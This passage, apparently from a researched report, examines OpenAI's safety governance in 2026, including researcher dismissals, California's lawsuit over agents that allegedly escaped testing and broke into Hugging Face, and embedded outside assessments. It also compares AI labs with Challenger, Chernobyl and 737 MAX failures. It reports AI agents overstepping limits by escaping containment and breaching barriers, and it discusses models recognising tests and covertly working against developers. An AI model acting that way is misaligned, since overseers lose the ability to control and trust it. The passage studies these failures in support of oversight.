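The company's motive is even harder to establish. Korbak believes he lost his job for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and Balesni believes all three put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. These are inferences, and because raising concerns was part of the job for all three, their having done so is weak evidence of why they were dismissed. Wang wrote that they were not the first to leave in suspicious circumstances. In 2024, Transformer reported, citing The Information, that OpenAI had dismissed two other safety researchers over alleged leaks. Those dismissals could reflect a habit of punishing critics,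 but safety researchers also handle a lot of confidential material and so have more chances to mishandle it.

The letter's broader claim, that unclear rules discourage safety work, does not depend on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. Even if Korbak did break a written rule, a colleague who has to speak to METR next week, and who knows neither the rule nor what Korbak said, will probably say as little as possible. But the remaining staff may understand the rules perfectly well, in which case the claim would be wrong even if OpenAI treated the three unfairly. So far the evidence that the remaining staff are afraid comes mainly from the people who were dismissed. An anonymous staff survey, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used, would be better evidence.

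OpenAI says its policies are clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing them "in real time". This part of the dispute would be easy to check. If written rules on sharing information with METR existed in July, OpenAI could publish them without discussing anyone's employment. The letter similarly asks for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

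### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. No court has tested the claims. The main allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are that OpenAI:

- knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring
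- assured the public that it tested them under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped
- broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models
- had a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability
- lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the state says it got from the company
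- obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and impose financial penalties, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The state is relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

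OpenAI had already called the July intrusion a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the lawsuit by saying that the company had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

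Pusateri's reply covers what OpenAI did after the intrusion and what has happened at other companies, but not the most specific allegation, that OpenAI had broken its own policies beforehand. The state's opening pages don't identify those policies. Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" may reflect hindsight bias, though the staff sightings and alerts in May and June are better evidence for it than the attack itself. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each incident was. If the case goes ahead, the court may obtain records of who saw the early warnings, which came in a period the independent investigators were not asked to cover.

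### The METR and Redwood pilot

An embedded assessor can see some internal records without a subpoena, though only those the company agrees to show. OpenAI tried this from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building.

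Researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report on the weaknesses they found in its monitoring, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had agreed not to reveal independently what it removed. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell how much is missing or whether it would change the conclusion.

Time also limits what assessors can learn. In the separate investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, the three researchers had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

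### The November agreements

On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

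| Assessor | Task | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published |
| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the two sides have yet to settle the scope of a second study, on monitoring |
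| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

**Access.** OpenAI says that, depending on the assessment, assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce will see the raw reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

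If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. This is the best feature of the agreement, because the committee has power over releases and will receive the unredacted findings.

Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by the blogger Zvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Both organisations can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer pilot.

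**Attestation.** Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week to save computing power. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. But if the only evidence of an ignored warning is someone's memory, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish it.

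### Objections to the terms

Many safety researchers said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

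The approved list can affect what an assessor learns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of 200 engineers know that a team ignored an alert, and OpenAI approves 20 of the 200 for interviews. Even if it picks them at random, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of the 20 knows about the alert. A company that wanted to hide the alert could leave all 5 off the list, but a search of Slack might still find it. After the October dismissals, approved employees may also be careful about what they tell an assessor.

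Other critics object to the choice of subjects. Zvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and California says OpenAI failed to follow them. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's first study is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Zvi also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine.

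OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The company also has reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who works inside several developers could carry one company's secrets to another. That risk justifies supervised devices and some redaction, but it is a poor reason to leave the company's compliance with its own rules out of all four studies.

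The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case as a pretext to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI kept METR on, but with a narrower task than METR wanted. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals contributed to this. Balesni recalled that assessors were already negotiating over small improvements in access in the week he left. The agreements are still worth having because they could show whether OpenAI's alignment tests miss dangerous behaviour, though probably not whether managers act on warnings.

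### What laws and agreements require

OpenAI could set most of these terms because few laws require an outside assessment of an AI model. The strongest rules are in the EU's AI Act, which has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, and developers that don't sign it must show that they meet the law by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

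The code covers all three subjects:

- **Responsibility.** A developer must assign the jobs of overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking severe risks. The executive who monitors the risks may not also run the work that creates them, such as research and development. This resembles the separation the Columbia investigators wanted at NASA, although that executive still works for the company.
- **Staff.** The developer must tell its staff every year how to report concerns and may not retaliate against those who do. Separately, the EU's general law on whistleblowers has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.
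- **Outside assessment.** Independent evaluators must assess the model as well as the developer's own staff, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains their internal governance, and they may not make false statements about how they follow it. The act forbids retaliation against safety staff who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company is breaking the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. The act requires disclosure of how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require an audit.

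California's act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate, but it does not mention outside assessors. An employee who tells METR about a danger may therefore have less protection under the act than one who tells the state, even if talking to METR is part of the job. An amendment could extend the protection to reports made to assessors whom the company has given access.

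New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessment of its safety controls. Zvi thinks this may be true, but points out that the announcement cited the accord and left out Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. Neither the accord nor Altman's promise obliges OpenAI to renew the agreements when the pilots end in 2027.

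## Whether accident findings apply to AI developers

Most of the evidence on how deadlines, disputes and unclear authority affect safety reviews comes from spacecraft, reactors, aircraft and oil wells. The argument for applying it to AI developers has three premises:

1. AI developers review their models for the same purpose as older industries review their machines.
2. They face the same pressures.
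3. Those pressures act through people and incentives more than through the technology.

If all three are true, we should expect reviews at AI developers to fail in similar ways. We still wouldn't know how often a failed review leads to a disaster.

### What the reviews are for

The first premise is the easiest to defend. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses a standard definition of a safety-critical system as one whose failure could kill people or cause significant property damage. The most capable AI models meet that definition in some uses.

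A readiness review for a capsule covers one vehicle on one mission, but an AI developer reviews a model before anyone has decided on most of its uses. Customers may use the same model to plan dinners and to manage hospital records.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, treat a model as one component of a larger system that includes its users, the company and the company's incentives. (AUC measures a model's accuracy, and the title means that a system that causes harm is unsafe however well its model scores.) They point out that Boeing defended a new subsystem on the 737 MAX by citing its success in a military tanker, although it worked differently in the airliner. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it tested a model in short conversations and then let it work alone for hours with internet access. AI safety reviews have the same purpose as reviews in other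 high-hazard fields, but AI reviewers often have to answer a broader question with narrower evidence.

### Three accidents mapped onto AI development

Barkett and colleagues make the most direct case for the second premise. They take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure, illustrate them with three accidents, and look for each one at AI developers.

| Mechanism | Accident | Counterpart in AI development |
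| --- | --- | --- |
| Production pressure | Challenger: after repeated delays, engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe | Rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety tests look like obstacles |
| False assurance from past success | Challenger: each safe flight made the next approval easier | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence for the next, more capable model |
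| Structural secrecy, when the ordinary division of work keeps information from people who need it | Three Mile Island: operators handled small faults informally, without reporting them | Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | 737 MAX: Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

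Three Mile Island is a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979, after a relief valve stuck open. The instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators' training had not covered that combination of faults. Over the years, the operators had also got used to working around minor problems, so the written procedures no longer matched what they did.

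The Boeing 737 MAX may be the closest parallel to AI development. Its MCAS software began as a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing gave it more control over the aircraft during development and judged each change acceptable. AI models also gain abilities in steps, and a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can accept a series of small increases in risk that it would have refused as a single increase.

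The mapping shows that the comparison is plausible, but not that AI developers are heading for an accident. Barkett and colleagues chose the three cases because investigators had documented them exceptionally well, and they accept that such cases don't show how often the mechanisms end in failure. The mechanisms are also very common. Nearly every large company has competitors, past successes and departments that don't talk to each other enough, so finding all four mechanisms at an AI developer is informative only if they are stronger there than at organisations that stay safe. Barkett and colleagues claim that competitive pressure in AI has few precedents outside wartime, but they don't measure it.

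Barkett and colleagues also concede that their evidence, such as the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies, fits companies that are learning as well as companies that are drifting towards failure. To tell the two apart, they propose looking at how policies change. A company that is learning would change its policies after new safety information and make its thresholds stricter or more precise, while one that is drifting would follow competitors' moves and loosen the wording.

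As already described, OpenAI began treating bad behaviour as grounds to block a launch after its sycophantic update, and Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause when safeguards fall short. The first revision looks like learning and the second more like drift. A larger sample would help, but in 2026 incidents and rival launches often came within weeks of each other, so a revision's timing may not show what caused it.

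The second premise is probably broadly true. AI developers face deadlines and competitors, and in at least one press account, OpenAI executives cited a release date when employees asked for better monitoring. But OpenAI also cancelled a release, and Anthropic postponed a training run. Nobody outside the companies knows how often that pressure overrides safety concerns.

### People, incentives and the technology

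Kroll and colleagues describe two failures, one at a bank and one at a reactor, that look rather alike. We would expect them to be quite different if the technology mattered most.

At Chernobyl, operators postponed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories had the power to meet their end-of-quarter production quotas. A late shift that didn't recognise the hazard then ran the test.

At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's own stress test showed that rising interest rates would greatly reduce the value of the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. Rates then rose, and about two and a half years after the change the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

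No machine failed at the bank, so the case supports the third premise fairly well. A 2023 review of 33 studies, which Barkett and colleagues cite, provides broader support. It found normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review covered research that applied the concept, so many of those researchers were presumably looking for it.

The technology under review still affects how open the evidence is to interpretation. NASA's managers accepted a crosswind limit without argument on the same day they disputed the effect of cold on Challenger's seals. People reviewing AI systems get few results as clear as a wind speed, so incentives can influence their conclusions more easily.

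AI agents also make accident findings harder to apply because, unlike valves, they can find ways through safety barriers. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so new that safety work has to start from scratch, and they object to discussing risk "from AI" as if the model were the whole danger. The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports their view, because staff had seen warnings and the tests were poorly monitored. But the agents also found their own way through the barriers. Methods designed for parts that wear out and people who make mistakes don't fully cover this behaviour. Computer security may be a better guide, because it assumes an opponent who looks for gaps.

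### Safety culture can't be installed

Older industries' remedies may not work for AI developers, even if the same failures occur there. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as a component that a company can add. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who complained that engineers talk about culture as if it were an operating system to install.

Kroll and colleagues argue that culture affects which actions people see as legitimate, but someone with authority still has to act. A junior pilot may feel free to overrule a captain, but whether that works depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a delayed flight to avoid a crash. They also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't sincere or the rest of the group saw it as a formality.

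Documents can become formalities too, as the Nimrod safety case did. Kroll and colleagues note that there are many competing standards for documenting AI systems but little research on whether any makes a system safer. System cards could therefore be useful to reviewers or merely reassuring, and there isn't yet enough evidence to tell which.

They think better of site reliability engineering, the practice that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Its main tool is an error budget. For example, if a company promises that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, the budget allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the team stops launching new features until the service is reliable again. Leaders can override the rule, but the practice deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written analysis afterwards.

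The error budget works because managers agree to the limit before they know which launch it will delay. Customers also notice outages at once, so reliability is good for business. The business case for safety is weaker, because the people an AI agent harms may not be customers. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety and profit conflict, the commitment to safety has to come from outside the company, for example from regulators.

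### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He resigned and explained why in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, an essay that The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

He mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting larger as systems become more capable. He considers his former colleagues hard-working and well-intentioned, but thinks a company that rushes from one launch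 to the next can't take enough care.

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that a former OpenAI safety employee wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also says they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before they build significantly more capable systems. In the meantime, he wants laboratories to "run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, with layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

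Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of what OpenAI's reviewers knew before each launch, and he published his criticism under his own name. But whether the company takes enough care is a judgement, and colleagues with the same information may disagree. The incidents that news reports quote from his essay, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, were already public, so they give outsiders little new evidence.

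Robinson's proposal also needs some care, because the nuclear and aviation industries have good safety practices but have let them weaken under pressure. Davis-Besse was a nuclear plant, and the 737 MAX had passed aviation certification. Kroll and colleagues' warning applies here, since a laboratory could hire nuclear engineers and copy their checklists without giving anyone the power to delay a launch. Robinson seems aware of the problem, because he wrote that rules and laws were not enough and that companies needed to talk about culture.

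OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The record supports the first claim, most clearly in the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But two of OpenAI's pauses came after agents had already escaped, which is the pattern Robinson describes.

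### The case for gradual release

The best defence of gradual release is that some faults only become obvious in use, as sycophancy did after OpenAI's April 2025 update. Barkett and colleagues describe the underlying dilemma that a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects, but people understand its effects only once it is widely used. A company that kept its models private for years might then release a far more capable one without having seen how the public uses any of them.

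The industries Robinson cites also learned by trial and error. According to *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), the first nuclear reactors had substantial inherent weaknesses that engineers tried to contain with added safety devices. Disasters such as Chernobyl showed that those devices could fail, which led to extensive research on reactors that are safe by design. Aviation has a similar history. Robinson can reply that AI developers should learn from those accidents without repeating them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he also argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown.

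The disagreement is largely about how many failures a company can recover from. In an example with invented numbers, a company makes 20 releases, each with a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure. If every failure is repairable, the company can expect to have two and learn from both. If one failure in 50 does irreversible damage, each release has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing it, and the chance over 20 releases is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4 per cent. If more capable models raise the share to one failure in five, the chance over 20 releases rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent, even if the company's method stays the same and its engineers have become very good at repairs.

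Gradual release is therefore a reasonable way to find faults only if people can undo them. It also does not prevent harm during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a slower public launch would not have stopped the intrusion.

In an ordinary staged release, the company moves to the next stage unless someone finds a failure. Barkett and colleagues propose keeping the stages but moving on only with positive evidence of safety, and giving the power to stop the release to someone who doesn't report to the managers who want to ship. The company still learns most of what it would from early users, but the process is slower and still depends on tests that can reveal the faults that matter.

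### Differences between AI and older technologies

Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and finds that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ greatly, because it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Six differences matter most for safety reviews, and they don't all support the same conclusion about whether accident findings apply to AI developers.

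AI has no agreed operating limits, so developers set their own thresholds and decide for themselves when safeguards are sufficient. Thiokol's engineers could at least compare the forecast temperature with that of the coldest earlier flight. Without a settled standard, accident findings about departures from standards are harder to apply to AI developers. But schedule pressure is also more dangerous, because a company can more easily reinterpret a limit it wrote itself shortly before a launch.

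AI developers also lack a long failure record, so reviewers can't calculate accident rates as they do for airliners, and some of the older methods don't transfer. Reviewers may also read too much into a short run of successes. Even with a 22 per cent chance of disaster per launch, 12 launches in a row would pass safely about one time in 20. By the same one-in-20 standard, the 87 successful shuttle flights between the Challenger and Columbia disasters could rule out only a risk above about 3.4 per cent per flight, and NASA still drew too much comfort from its record. AI developers have even less basis for reassurance, because each launch may involve a substantially different model.

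An AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it, which a rubber seal can't do. The comparison is weakest here, and nuclear or aviation experts may have little to offer. Six more weeks of testing would find many of the faults in an ordinary machine, but might find very little in a model that recognises the tests. Better planning alone won't fix a misleading test, which is a strong reason to take Robinson's call for new science seriously.

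AI developers have an advantage over the organisations in accident studies because they can update a product quickly after release, and this weakens the comparison. OpenAI restored an older version of its chatbot in about a day, whereas engineers cannot recall a rocket after liftoff. But managers who know they can withdraw a model may approve it with more doubts unresolved. Updates can also spread a fault quickly. Kroll and colleagues mention a badly formatted 2024 update to a security program that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

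That advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. People can copy the weights within hours, and no company can recall every copy. Publishing weights is therefore much more like a launch, and a deadline that cuts short the final review does more harm. Developers that keep their weights private would lose the same advantage if the weights were stolen.

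The last difference is that an AI developer's rivals may not wait for it. In 2003, NASA had no competitor about to fly a less safe shuttle, so a delay could not have put more astronauts at risk in that way. An AI company can argue that if it pauses, a more careless developer will take the lead. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging companies to release immature systems sooner.

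This weakens the simple advice to wait for more evidence, because waiting may itself reduce safety. It also makes schedule pressure harder to resist, since a manager who wants to keep the date can now give a safety reason for doing so. The reason may be sincere and even correct, but the company that offers it also profits from going first, and reviewers can rarely check what a rival would do. The reason also doesn't justify skipping precautions that would barely shorten the lead, such as confirming that a test computer has no route to the internet.
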